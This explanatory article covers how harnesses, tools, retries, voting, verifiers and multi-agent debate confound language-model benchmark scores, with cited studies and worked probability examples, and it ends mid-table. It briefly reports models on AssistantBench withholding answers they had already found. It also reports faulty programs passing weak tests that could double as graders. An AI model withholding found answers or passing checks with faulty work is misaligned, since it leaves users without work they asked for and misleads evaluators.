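# Separating a Language Model's Own Contribution from the Effects of Tools, Perception Modules and Extra Calls

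## What a score measures when a model runs inside a larger program

A language model is a trained network that takes an input, usually text, and returns an output. Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for grading the answers. In many published results, the model runs inside a larger program that describes images for it, runs software for it, stores its notes, or gives it the same question several times. When such a system scores higher than an older one, the improvement may come from the model, the added parts, the extra attempts, or how well these fit together. The source of the improvement matters to anyone choosing a model to buy and to governments trying to judge how dangerous a model could become.

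A model can do little on its own. Hugging Face's glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) describes it as having no memory between calls, where a call is one request to the model and its reply. The model can write a request to run a program, but other software has to run it. The harness, which many papers call the "scaffold", is all the software around the model: the prompts, the loop that calls the model repeatedly, the tools, the memory, the retries and the stopping rule. A model and its harness together make an agent. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating an agent therefore means evaluating the harness and the model working together.

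### One task, followed through a pipeline

Suppose a task consists of a photograph of a printed bar chart of a town's monthly rainfall and the question "How many months were wetter than the average month?"

The photograph goes first to a perception module, which turns images or other raw input into text or symbols before the model reasons about them. Here it produces a table of twelve numbers. If the model reads images badly, this step could account for nearly the whole score. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) measured a gap of this kind on a task that required estimating redshift, the stretching of a galaxy's light, from galaxy images. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average, a general language model answering alone scored −2.70, while a specialist network trained for galaxy images scored 0.75. The agent in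 that study had to find and run the specialist itself, so the specialist was not strictly a perception module, but the gap suggests how much a good image reader can add.

Next the model plans to average the twelve numbers and then count the months above the average. Most people mean this kind of planning when they speak of a model's ability, but the plan may depend partly on the harness, whose prompt can ask for a plan or contain one. Wiedmann and colleagues varied the instructions they gave their agents, from the task alone to a full recipe. In their main experiments, the instructions mattered more than model size or the time allowed.

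The model then outputs a request for a tool, a program the harness can run, such as a code interpreter or search engine. The harness runs the calculation and pastes the result into the next call. The tool contributes exact arithmetic, but the model still has to specify what to calculate.

Now the harness requests three final answers instead of one. A model's output varies from run to run, so three drafts give three chances of a correct one, and simple probability formulas give the size of that benefit. The extra drafts help only if a verifier, a component that checks candidate answers, chooses well among them. The verifier might be a unit test, which runs code and compares its output with the expected output, or a proof checker for mathematics. In the rainfall task, it could recount from the table and reject any draft that disagrees, but it could not catch a bar that the perception module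 had misread, because the table would contain the same error.

These roles overlap in real pipelines. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do on long tasks, uses a harness called Triframe (METR, 2026). Before each action, one model-driven helper proposes a strategy, several others draft possible actions, and a further set rates the drafts. The harness carries out only the top-rated action. Because model calls both draft and check the actions, a better model could improve every stage at once, and no single stage isolates the model's contribution.

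### Two systems and a twenty-point gap

In an invented comparison, System A has a new model, a code interpreter and ten calls per task, and it solves 70% of a benchmark. System B has an old model, no tools and one call per task, and it solves 50%. The 20-point gap doesn't show that the new model is 20 points better, because the systems also differ in their tools and number of calls.

The interpreter or the nine extra calls could also account for those 20 points. Both are confounds, meaning that they change together with the factor under study, so either they or that factor could have caused the effect. The choice of model (old or new), tools (with or without) and number of calls (one or ten) allows eight possible systems, and the comparison ran two of them. If the old model also reached 70% with the interpreter and ten calls, the new model would have added nothing in that setting. If the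 new model reached 70% in one call without tools, the pipeline would have added nothing to it. The published numbers fit both cases, as well as a third in which only the new model can use the interpreter. In that case the gain would depend on having both, and there would be no unique way to divide it between them.

Running more tasks does not help. It pins down the 20 points more precisely and leaves their cause exactly as uncertain as before.

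### Four things a score could be for

The target quantity is what a score is supposed to measure, and it determines whether the effects of tools and extra calls distort the score or belong in it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's official guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), was written for a group of nine countries and the European Union. It asks evaluators to decide why they are testing before they decide how. Four targets are common.

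To find out whether a new training method worked, a researcher needs to test every model through the same minimal interface, with the same plain prompts and the same few tools. Such comparisons used to be scarce. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, looked for earlier results from nine models on nine agent benchmarks. They found only two benchmarks on which anyone had run four or more of those models in the same harness.

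A programmer who will use a model in its provider's own harness, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, cares about how the model performs with the features the provider designed for it. A provider can also train its model to suit its harness.

Someone assessing danger needs to know what a model can do after the best effort to draw out its ability. Evaluators call this effort capability elicitation. METR (2024) ran early experiments on how much ability modest further effort might add, reasoning that a developer could make that effort after the test, or a thief could do so with stolen model weights.

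Finally, a score may be meant to measure the whole system as deployed, including its price and how people use it. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how far a benchmark can be from measuring this. NovelQA presents all its questions about a novel in one batch, but real readers ask one at a time, so a model that takes in the full text must process the book again for each question. Looking up only the relevant passages was about as accurate as processing the full text and cost half as much on the benchmark, but less than a twentieth as much when questions were asked one at a time.

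One score cannot measure all four targets, because two models can rank differently depending on the target. This happened on CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a December 2025 post by the leaderboard's team, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in the team's shared harness, while the older Opus 4.1 scored 51%. In Claude Code, Opus 4.5 scored 78%, while Opus 4.1 scored almost ten points lower than it had in the shared harness. The team was unsure why. Anthropic might have tuned the newer models to Claude Code, or the shared harness's detailed instructions, which help weaker models, might have hindered a stronger one. Correcting grading errors and dropping one broken task then raised the 78% to 95%, a gain due to neither the model nor the harness. A public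 dispute over ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small interactive games, is also about which target to measure.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, observe that people read the same agent score as a fact about the model, as a sign of the field's progress, and as a fact about the agent. They argue that only the last reading is well defined. That seems slightly too strict, because "Opus 4.5 scores 42% in this harness" is a well-defined fact about Opus 4.5. The problem arises when people cite the score without the harness.

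### Why "no harness" is not an option

No test can run a model without a harness. *MedicalHarness* (2026) defines a harness as three procedures: one selects what the model sees, one carries out its actions and updates the situation, and one ends the run. Even a single exam question needs all three in some form, because somebody has to write the prompt, limit how much text the model can read and produce, and decide when an answer counts as final. Even a "minimal" harness therefore has settings, which are ones that its designer considers neutral.

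Those settings can matter a good deal. The benchmark AssistantBench instructs agents not to guess. When Kapoor and colleagues went through the logs for their 2025 leaderboard, they found that some models, including Opus 4.1, followed this instruction so cautiously that they withheld answers they had already found, which lowered their accuracy. A different wording might have favoured them, and neither wording is obviously neutral. The International Network notes more generally that results from a prompt that suits a model badly reveal little about what that model could do. A shared harness gives every model the same conditions, but those conditions can still put some models at a disadvantage.

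### Harnesses that hurt, and uneven tuning

A harness can lower a model's score as well as raise it, so the bare model's score is not a floor. Zhang and colleagues list a case from the software company Vercel in which cutting an agent's tools from fifteen to two raised its success rate from 80% to 100%. Wiedmann and colleagues included a set of astronomy questions on which the general model alone got 96.7% right and the available specialist model got 67.1%. Agents that could consult the specialist averaged 68.5%, about 28 points below the general model alone. Three of the four levels of information in the experiment named the specialist as the model associated with the task, which probably encouraged agents to defer to it.

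More elaborate engineering does not guarantee a gain either. METR compared Claude Code and Codex with its own simpler harnesses, measuring how long a task each agent could manage, and found no significant difference. Claude Code beat METR's simple loop in 50.7% of statistical resamplings, and Codex beat METR's Triframe harness in 14.5%. METR attributes this to companies building these products for people who check in on the work, while its tests run unattended. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5, running in Codex, often finished by offering further help even though no user was present.

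A harness can also score poorly because it was not properly fitted to the test. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a study of five coding harnesses in which one scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter, the code connecting it to the benchmark, and 73.4% with a full one. If this harness had been tested with its minimal adapter against a competitor with a full one, readers would have seen a gap of up to 54 points and credited it to better design.

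Uneven tuning effort is therefore a confound even when both sides have the same tools and the same number of calls. It is also the confound most likely to arise unintentionally, since developers know their own system best and care most about its result. When Kapoor and colleagues re-ran published coding and web agents for their 2024 paper, many of the reported scores were above the best of five new runs, while some of the reported baselines were below the worst of five. Unequal tuning would produce that pattern, but so would luck or bugs. There is also no agreed unit of effort, whether hours of work or number of prompts tried. The International Network advises evaluators who refine a test step by step to record each change and its effect on the results.

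### From simple retries to long tasks

Much of the current argument comes from that 2024 paper. It used HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems on which researchers had claimed record scores for several elaborate agents. Reflexion has the model write a critique of its failed attempt before trying again, LDB debugs the failing code, and LATS explores alternative paths to a solution. Kapoor and colleagues compared these agents with two deliberately simple baselines. "Retry" calls the model again, up to five times in all, whenever its code fails the example tests supplied with the problem. "Warming" does the same while gradually raising the temperature, a setting that makes the output more random. All the rows below use GPT-4 and show averages over five runs.

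| System | Accuracy | Cost for all 164 problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, one call | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| Retry | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| Warming | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| Reflexion | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| LDB | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| LATS | 88.0% | $134.50 |

LDB and warming differ by less than one problem. LATS cost over fifty times as much as warming and did no better than a single plain call. The paper concluded that evaluations must control for cost even when nobody cares about the money, because retrying can raise accuracy without any new idea. Its authors knew of no earlier paper that had compared such an agent with these baselines on HumanEval, so the evidence had not justified the credit given to planning and reflection, though that credit might still be correct. HumanEval suited retries because it came with tests that could check each attempt and GPT-4's starting score left little room for improvement.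 The paper left open whether the elaborate methods would help on harder work such as SWE-bench, where agents fix real bugs in public software projects.

Benchmarks then moved towards that kind of work. The harness acts once on a single question, but on a task of a hundred steps it acts at every step, trimming long history, reporting errors back and determining when to abandon the attempt. Zhang and colleagues stress that the model receives only what the harness passes on, so a detail dropped early is missing from every later decision. Long tasks also made the obvious control experiments expensive. The HumanEval baselines cost a few dollars. SWE-bench has more than 2,000 tasks, and the developers of one well-known agent set a limit of $4 per task. At that limit, a single pass could cost over $8,000, not counting repeat runs or baselines.

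Researchers still disagree about how much the harness matters on such tasks. Zhang and colleagues hold that, among models of similar strength, it often matters more than the choice of model. By contrast, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, found that the model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success and the harness for 1.5%, across more than 25,000 runs on scientific tasks. But they compared just two harnesses, both fairly plain loops, and three models ranging from GPT-4o, a 2024 release, to the much stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5. Testing such different models in such similar harnesses would increase the model's share of the variation, so both groups could be right about the systems they studied.

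## How much extra calls add on their own

A system that calls its model many times should get credit for its design only if it outperforms plain repetition with the same number of calls.

### Many tries and a perfect verifier

Suppose a model solves a task with probability p on each try, the tries are independent, and a perfect verifier recognises a correct answer whenever one turns up. The system fails only if every try fails. One try fails with probability 1 − p, so k tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and the chance of success is

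1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.2 and k = 10, this comes to 0.89. With nine extra calls and the verifier, a model that is right one time in five scores about as well as one that is right nine times in ten. Each extra call adds less than the one before, from 16 percentage points for the second call to less than 3 for the tenth. Coverage is the share of a benchmark's tasks with at least one correct try.

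The formula assumes independent tries, which is reasonable for plain repeated calls. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) analysed published logs of a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, answering 500 competition mathematics problems 256 times each in each of five sessions. Each problem's success rate varied between sessions barely more than chance would produce, so each problem behaved as if it had a fixed p.

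### Voting when nothing can check the answers

Without a verifier, the harness can choose among answers by self-consistency, which means drawing several independent answers from one model and returning the most common one. When answers are either right or wrong, a vote among five succeeds if at least three are right. If each answer has probability p = 0.6 of being right, the chances of three, four and five right answers are 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078, for a total of 0.68. At p = 0.4, the total is 0.32. Voting therefore raises accuracy on tasks the model usually gets right and lowers it on tasks the model usually gets wrong.

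When there are many possible wrong answers, the correct one can win with less than half the votes. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of six wrong answers 10% of the time. If the harness breaks ties at random, five votes pick the right answer about 60% of the time, compared with 32% if all the wrong votes went to the same answer. With enough votes, success is almost certain. But if the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, adding votes pushes the success rate towards zero.

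Bay and Yearick call the resulting limit the modal ceiling. With more votes, the winner converges on the model's most common answer, so voting accuracy levels off at the share of problems where that answer is correct. In the mathematics logs, a single answer was right about 27% of the time. Voting levelled off at 45% by about 64 answers, while coverage reached 88%. The model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, so most of the voting score came from problems where its errors were spread over many different answers and the correct one won without a majority. The same model could score 27%, 45% or 88%, depending on how many answers the harness collected and how it chose among them.

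The gap between 45% and 88% consists of problems that the model sometimes solves but for which the correct answer is not its most common one. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found many such problems after sampling 10,000 answers to each question in a set of mathematics problems. The correct answer was often present but rare, so a vote would miss it but a verifier could pick it out.

### Why an average hides the effect

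These formulas apply to one task at a time, and a benchmark's average success rate is not enough to predict how extra calls will change the score. Both benchmarks below have a one-call score of 50%, and each answer is either right or wrong.

| Benchmark | One call | Five votes | Five tries, perfect verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the tasks at p = 0.9, half at p = 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| All tasks at p = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.97 |

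On the mixed benchmark, voting raises the success rate on easy tasks from 0.90 to 0.99 and lowers it on hard tasks from 0.10 to 0.01. The mean doesn't change, even though the success rate on nearly every task does. A perfect verifier raises the hard tasks only to 0.41, whereas on the uniform benchmark it raises every task to 0.97. The verifier's overall gain is therefore 20 points on the mixed benchmark and 47 on the uniform one. An evaluator who saw only those two gains might attribute the difference to a better harness.

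Putting an average p into the formula therefore overstates coverage whenever tasks differ in difficulty, as Bay and Yearick prove. In their mathematics logs, the average p was 0.27, which would predict 96% coverage after ten tries and almost 100% after 256. The measured coverage after 256 tries was 88%.

The hardest tasks also slow the growth of coverage. On any single task, each extra try cuts the chance that every try fails by a constant factor. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) showed that the average failure rate across tasks can fall much more slowly, as a power of the number of tries, because a small share of tasks with tiny success rates stays unsolved long after the others. *More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) notes that the exponent is commonly below 1. With an exponent of 0.5, halving the failure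 rate takes four times as many tries.

Two systems with the same model, verifier and call budget can score differently just because they order their calls differently. Meir and colleagues compare a harness that works on each problem until it is solved with one that tries every unsolved problem once per round, dropping problems as they are solved. In their example with eight problems and 120 tries, the first harness uses up its tries on the third problem and never reaches the other five. They prove that the second harness solves more problems on average for the same number of tries, whatever the mix of difficulties.

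When tasks vary in difficulty, average accuracy under voting can rise and then fall as calls increase, as *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) found in experiments. Suppose a single call is correct with probability 0.9 on half the tasks and 0.45 on the other half. Average accuracy is 0.675 with one call and 0.70 with five votes, because the easy tasks improve quickly while the hard ones decline slowly. With a very large number of votes, it approaches 0.50. Testing only one number of votes would not reveal this pattern.

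A small average gain from voting can hide large changes on individual questions. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to each of the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond. Voting raised mean accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% but lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions. The worst-hit question lost 47 points, and a few gained as much as 66. The 56.6% figure somewhat exaggerates the harm because it includes questions with very small losses.

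### What an imperfect verifier does to the gains

Most verifiers make mistakes. Unit tests miss bugs, and a model acting as judge can accept a plausible error. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) describes such a verifier by two rates: it accepts a correct answer with probability τ and a wrong one with probability f. Each try then produces an accepted correct answer with probability τp, and an accepted answer of either kind with probability s = τp + f(1 − p). If the harness returns the first accepted answer, its chance of being right within k tries is

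(τp / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^k)

The second factor approaches 1 as k grows, so the success rate cannot exceed τp / s, however many calls are made. With p = 0.2 again, consider a verifier that accepts every correct answer and one in ten wrong answers. Two tries give a success rate of 0.34, close to the 0.36 from a perfect verifier, so an experiment with few tries can make a flawed verifier look nearly perfect. Ten tries give 0.69 instead of 0.89, and the limit is 0.71. On a harder task with p = 0.02, the limit is only 0.17.

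Retries also make accepted answers less reliable. Easy tasks tend to get an accepted answer early, so later tries fall mostly on hard tasks, where wrong answers are more common. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) presents a simple model of this, using values measured for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. In it, 58% of tasks are easy, and each try at one has an 87% chance of being correct. For the remaining, hard tasks, the chance is 13%. The verifier accepts all correct programs and a quarter of wrong ones. These values imply that an answer accepted on the first try is correct 84% of the time, compared with 58% on the second try and 42% on the third.

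Stroebl and colleagues measured this problem directly by using HumanEval's original tests as the verifier and a much more thorough set of tests to judge whether programs were correct. Weaker models passed the original tests with faulty programs more often than stronger models did. Several of the weaker models could not have matched a single call to GPT-4o even with unlimited retries. If the original tests had also been the benchmark, these faulty programs would have counted as successes and the gap would have disappeared. Any harness that retries until its program passes the same tests that will later grade it runs the same risk.

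### How many calls the baseline should get

Elaborate methods often use more calls than their names suggest. In Self-Refine, the model writes an answer, then criticises and rewrites it in each round, so three rounds take seven calls. Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, argues that the fair comparison is with self-consistency, a vote over independent answers, using the same amount of compute. Self-consistency works with any number of answers, so its accuracy can be plotted against compute, and another method is better only if its accuracy is above that curve.

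Drawing that curve requires a definition of cost. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, proposes one in a framework called Parity-Aware Compute Evaluation, alongside an audit of nine published studies. The framework is for multi-agent systems, in which several calls play the part of separate agents and read each other's messages. It tracks six resources:

- thinking tokens, which the model writes while reasoning, before it answers (a token is a word or part of a word)
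- total tokens, both read and written
- money
- elapsed time
- the number of independent samples
- the number of tool and verifier runs

Evaluators compare these resources separately and never add them up, because two systems that match on one can differ widely on another. Five samples that run in parallel may take no longer than one but cost five times as much. A unit test uses few tokens but supplies information that the model did not have. Under the framework, evaluators should choose which resources to match before they see the results, and mark any they did not measure as unreported instead of assuming they were equal.

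### Splitting a gain into two parts

Let p_A be the accuracy of a multi-agent system, p_G the accuracy of one plain call, and f the best accuracy that calls could reach on the system's budget without reading each other's work. Then

p_A − p_G = (p_A − f) + (f − p_G)

Suppose one call scores 60%, a debate between agents scores 70%, and the best uncoordinated use of the debate's budget scores 72%. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's terms, the 12-point gain from 60% to 72% is the compute scaling effect, and the 2-point drop from 72% to 70% is the coordination effect. Together they make up the debate's 10-point gain over one call.

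The equation is an accounting identity and does not establish a cause. It holds for any value of f, because f cancels out, so no experiment could refute it. Nobody can observe f either, since finding it would mean trying every possible arrangement of separate calls. Evaluators instead use the score of a particular vote, and the split depends on which vote they choose. If a vote over five answers scores 68% and the evaluator uses that in place of 72%, the coordination effect changes from −2 to +2 with no change in the debate. The coordination term also includes the effects of all other differences between the debate and the separate calls, such as longer prompts and different instructions, so even a reliably positive value would not show that the agents had learned from one another.

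An imperfect baseline can still support a firm conclusion in one direction, depending on its budget.

| | System scores higher | System scores the same or lower |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline used less | Undetermined: the larger budget could explain the gain | Gain ruled out |
| Baseline used the same | Gain confirmed over this baseline | Gain ruled out |
| Baseline used more | Gain confirmed over this baseline | Undetermined: the baseline's larger budget could explain its score |

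A baseline that uses fewer resources can rule out a gain by scoring at least as high as the system, because the system could have used that simpler method and had budget to spare, but it cannot confirm a gain. The 2024 HumanEval comparison contains both cases, with money as the resource. LATS scored lower than the much cheaper warming baseline, which rules out an advantage on that test. LDB scored slightly higher than warming but also cost more, so the comparison neither confirms nor rules out a gain. This reasoning assumes the scores are exact, so a real comparison also needs error bars. Even a confirmed gain is only over one baseline, since a better use of the same budget might still score higher.

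### What a debate costs in samples

To confirm a gain for a debate, an evaluator needs to know how many independent samples the same tokens would buy. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi derives the number for a debate in which every agent answers alone in round one, then in each later round rereads the question along with the other agents' latest messages and writes a new answer:

k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

Here k is the number of independent samples that use as many tokens as the debate, K is the number of agents, T is the number of rounds, and r is the fraction of a single sample's tokens that the model writes rather than reads as question and instructions. The term KT is the number of calls. The other term accounts for the messages agents read from each other. In each of the T − 1 rounds after the first, each of the K agents reads K − 1 messages, and each message adds a fraction r of a full sample's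 tokens.

In a debate with five agents and two rounds, a 400-token prompt and 400-token answers give r = 0.5. One independent sample uses 800 tokens, so the first round uses 4,000. In the second round, each agent also reads four 400-token messages, which brings each call to 2,400 tokens and the round to 12,000. The whole debate uses 16,000 tokens, as many as 20 independent samples. The formula gives the same result: 10 + 1 × 5 × 4 × 0.5 = 20.

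A baseline that votes over five samples, one per agent, would use a quarter of this debate's tokens. It can still be useful, because the evaluator can count the five existing first-round answers without making new calls. If the vote matches the final result, the later rounds added nothing to accuracy. If the debate is more accurate, the evaluator still needs the 20-sample vote.

The answer also depends on what the evaluator counts. Mirzaei counts only the tokens that a model writes, so the debate is equivalent to ten samples, because it consists of ten calls that each write one answer. The design affects the count more in longer debates. With five agents and three rounds, the formula gives 35 samples, or about 52 if every agent rereads all earlier messages, including its own.

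### Whether agents with the same evidence can help each other

PACE shows mathematically that if all the agents receive the same evidence, their conversation cannot contain any information about the answer beyond what that evidence provides. Each message depends only on the shared evidence, earlier messages and random choices, none of which adds a new fact. An ideal reader who has the question would therefore be no more accurate after reading the transcript.

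But a real model, unlike the ideal reader, has not already drawn every possible conclusion from the question. The question "What is 4,217 × 3,968?" fully determines its answer, so written working adds no information in this sense, but most people need it to get the answer. Repeated sampling adds no information either, yet voting raised the small mathematics model's score from 27% to 45%. The result therefore doesn't show that debate is useless, since the same reasoning would make voting useless too. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi says that the result does not rank debate against voting with equal compute, which only experiments can do.

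The result also does not apply when a tool brings in outside information, such as the outcome of a unit test, or when agents hold different evidence. Suppose three agents each see one random bit, 0 or 1, and the question is whether the sum is odd. Any one or two of them can do no better than guess, but the three bits together determine the answer. To find it, the agents must still report their bits and use them correctly.

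A simple model from the same paper shows how discussion could help or hurt agents that share the same evidence. If in each round a wrong agent becomes right with probability 0.2 and a right agent becomes wrong with probability 0.1, average accuracy moves towards 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.1), or about 67%. Agents that start at 50% accuracy improve to 55% after one round, while agents that start at 80% fall to 76%. Copying can also remove the benefit of voting. If five agents are each right with probability 0.6 and vote immediately, the majority is right 68% of the time. If they first copy one another at random until they all agree, the group is right only 60% of the time, no better than a single call. Real agents may behave less simply, since an agent that disagrees with four others is probably more likely to switch than one that disagrees with a single peer.

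## Experiments that give both sides the same budget

In an equal-budget experiment, researchers measure how much budget a pipeline of many calls uses, then give the same model an equal budget to generate independent answers and choose among them by vote.

### Self-criticism against more attempts

Three rounds of Self-Refine take seven calls, so a gain over one call could come from the criticism or from the six extra calls. In July 2026, Mirzaei tested which was responsible, using small open Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Each model attempted 150 school word problems from GSM8K and 150 competition problems from MATH-500.

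For the baseline, each model answered every question 16 times, and Mirzaei drew random subsets of those answers to find out how accurate votes of different sizes would be. The budget was the number of tokens the model wrote, including critiques. Seven calls can use fewer tokens than seven independent answers. With the 7B model on the word problems, Self-Refine used about as many tokens as five answers, so Mirzaei compared it with a vote of roughly five answers.

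| Model and benchmark | One answer | Self-Refine | Vote at the same cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 72.0% | 72.0% | 78.3% |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 47.3% | 47.3% | 53.6% |
| 3B, GSM8K | 83.3% | 83.3% | 88.1% |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 61.3% | 58.7% | 63.7% |
| 7B, GSM8K | 88.7% | 88.7% | 92.3% |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 66.7% | 66.7% | 73.0% |

In five of the six rows, Self-Refine scored exactly the same as a single answer. The vote was ahead in all six, by 3.6 to 6.3 points. Mirzaei ran 36 such comparisons across seven methods. No method was reliably better than voting with the same budget, and ten results were reliably worse, all from methods in which the model inspects its own output. Only two of the ten remain significant under a stricter correction for running 36 tests. With 150 questions, the experiment could usually detect differences of five or six points, so it could have missed smaller benefits.

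Part of the voting advantage on MATH-500 may come from a length limit. Mirzaei capped each call at 1,024 tokens, which cut off some long solutions before the final answer. This does more harm to a method that relies on one final answer than to a vote, which can still be correct when a few answers are unfinished. On the questions that every method finished, the 7B model's deficit with Self-Refine shrank from 6.3 to 4.5 points.

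Best-of-N, another of the seven methods, allows a cleaner test. The model writes eight answers and picks the best one. Mirzaei compared its pick with a vote over the same eight answers, so only the final choice differed. Voting won by 5 to 17 points with the two smaller models, but by only 1.3 and 2.0 points with the 7B model, which could be chance. The gap narrowed mainly because the larger model's pick agreed with the vote more often. When the two disagreed and one was right, the vote was still usually the right one. Current frontier models are far stronger and may judge better.

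In the same experiment, Reflexion scored well with the 1.5B model without ever retrying. Reflexion retries only if the model judges its own answer wrong, and the model judged all 300 of its answers correct, so the score came from first attempts alone. An evaluator who recorded only accuracy and resource use would have mistaken Reflexion for an efficient and effective method.

These results apply to questions with one checkable answer. Self-Refine was designed largely for open-ended writing, where there is more for a critique to improve and a harness cannot count identical answers.

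### Debate against a vote

Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, ran debates with 23 open models of 0.6 to 109 billion parameters. Three copies of a model debated for three rounds, producing nine answers. The baseline was a vote over nine independent answers from the same model. The table gives averages over the 23 models, with 100 questions per task.

| Task | One answer | Debate | Vote over nine |
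|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| MMLU (academic questions) | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Debate beat a single answer by 3.3 to 6.6 points on the three tasks that left room for improvement. It had no reliable lead over a vote among nine answers on any task, and it was reliably worse on CommonsenseQA. Debate and voting produced almost the same number of tokens, but debate used 3.4 times as many in total because the agents kept rereading each other's output.

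Ferreira and colleagues varied the number of rounds in ten teams of mixed models. Accuracy rose from 84.6% with one round, before any exchange, to 87.2% with two, and then stayed flat through five.

Ferreira and colleagues had 80 teams of three different models debate, and compared them with votes over nine answers from the same three models. Debate scored about one point lower. Supporters of debate often argue for using different models because they make different mistakes. Mixing models may well help, but it would help voting too.

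The same study shows how an equal-budget test can be unfair to the more elaborate system. Some debate transcripts were longer than the models could read, and the software cut them off without warning. Debate appeared to trail the vote by 1.8 points until the researchers fixed this, after which the two were level.

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compares debates among five agents with a vote over the same agents' first-round answers. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi averaged the results over 14 pairings of model and benchmark. Accuracy was 0.670 for a single run, 0.715 for the debate and 0.747 for the vote. The debate's gain of 4.5 points over a single run should not be credited to the discussion, because the vote gained 7.7 points without it and the discussion lost 3.2 of them.

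Choi and colleagues explain this with a model of debate in which a round of discussion changes individual agents' minds but leaves their average belief in the right answer the same, so the only gain comes from voting.

### A planner, an executor and a critic

Many agent teams divide the work, unlike debaters, who all do the same job. In *At Equal Inference Cost*, Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026) built a team with a planner that sets goals, an executor that acts, and a critic that comments when the executor gets stuck. One 7B model filled all three roles. They used an automatic search to rewrite the prompts and keep the versions that worked better, and gave the team and a single agent the same total number of calls for this search.

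On 134 household tasks in the simulated environment ALFWorld, the team then succeeded 76.9% of the time and the single agent 75.4%. The team alone solved nine tasks and the single agent alone solved seven, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The equal budget covered only the search for prompts. In the final test, the team averaged 32.2 calls per task and the single agent 18.0, so the team had no reliable advantage even with 1.8 times as many calls. On a simulated shopping site, the team scored lower than the single agent, though that difference could also be due to chance.

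The equal search budget may have put the team at a disadvantage. Each trial of the team takes more calls, so the search could try fewer versions of its prompts, and it ended with empty prompts for the planner and critic. Dylan and colleagues therefore also ran the team's search with two to three times as many calls, and the team and the single agent then tied at 73.9%. This makes lack of tuning a less likely explanation for the team's results, at least when one small model plays every role.

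### An audit of nine studies

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reexamined the tables of nine published studies, covering 516 multi-agent configurations, to see how often the choice of baseline changes a result. Five of the studies compared the same systems with both a greedy pass, which builds one answer from the model's most probable next tokens, and a sampled baseline such as a vote. They reported 318 such pairs of comparisons. The multi-agent system beat the greedy pass in 123 of them, but 53 of those gains disappeared when the baseline was sampled.

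Only 15 of the 53 gains that vanished had been clearly larger than chance. Many of the others may never have been real, even compared with a single call. The 70 gains that survived are also uncertain, because the sampled baselines often had a smaller budget than the team or one that nobody recorded.

One of the nine studies, *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (2026) by Jwalapuram and colleagues, recorded costs in dollars. In 51 of 105 comparisons, the simpler baseline was both cheaper and more accurate than the multi-agent system.

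The audit shows that changing the baseline can reverse a published result, but it can't show how common false gains are across the literature. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi chose the studies without a systematic search, six of the nine were designed to test multi-agent claims sceptically, and one study supplied 180 of the 516 configurations.

### Split evidence and a placebo

Agents debating an exam question have little new information to exchange, because they all see the same text. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi therefore ran two experiments with Llama 3.1 8B, one in which all agents saw the same evidence and one in which each agent held only part of it.

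In a test with shared evidence, five copies of the model debated 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, for three rounds. They scored 56.7% using about 19,600 tokens per question, while a vote over 16 answers scored 58.1% using about 14,000. The difference could be due to chance, but debate is unlikely to have been better by more than about 3.5 points. Agreement was much weaker evidence of correctness after discussion, since all five agents ended up agreeing on a wrong answer in 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers.

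The other experiment used a hidden profile, a type of puzzle from research on human groups. Five agents had to choose the best of four candidates. Every agent saw four facts that favoured a decoy. Six further facts together pointed to the right candidate, but each agent saw only two of them, so the agents needed to share them to find the answer.

| Setup | Accuracy | Tokens per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
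| One call that sees all the facts | 92.5% | 777 |
| Debate with placebo messages | 24.8% | 34,819 |
| Debate with real messages | 18.2% | 23,604 |
| Vote over 30 partial-view answers | 1.0% | 23,002 |

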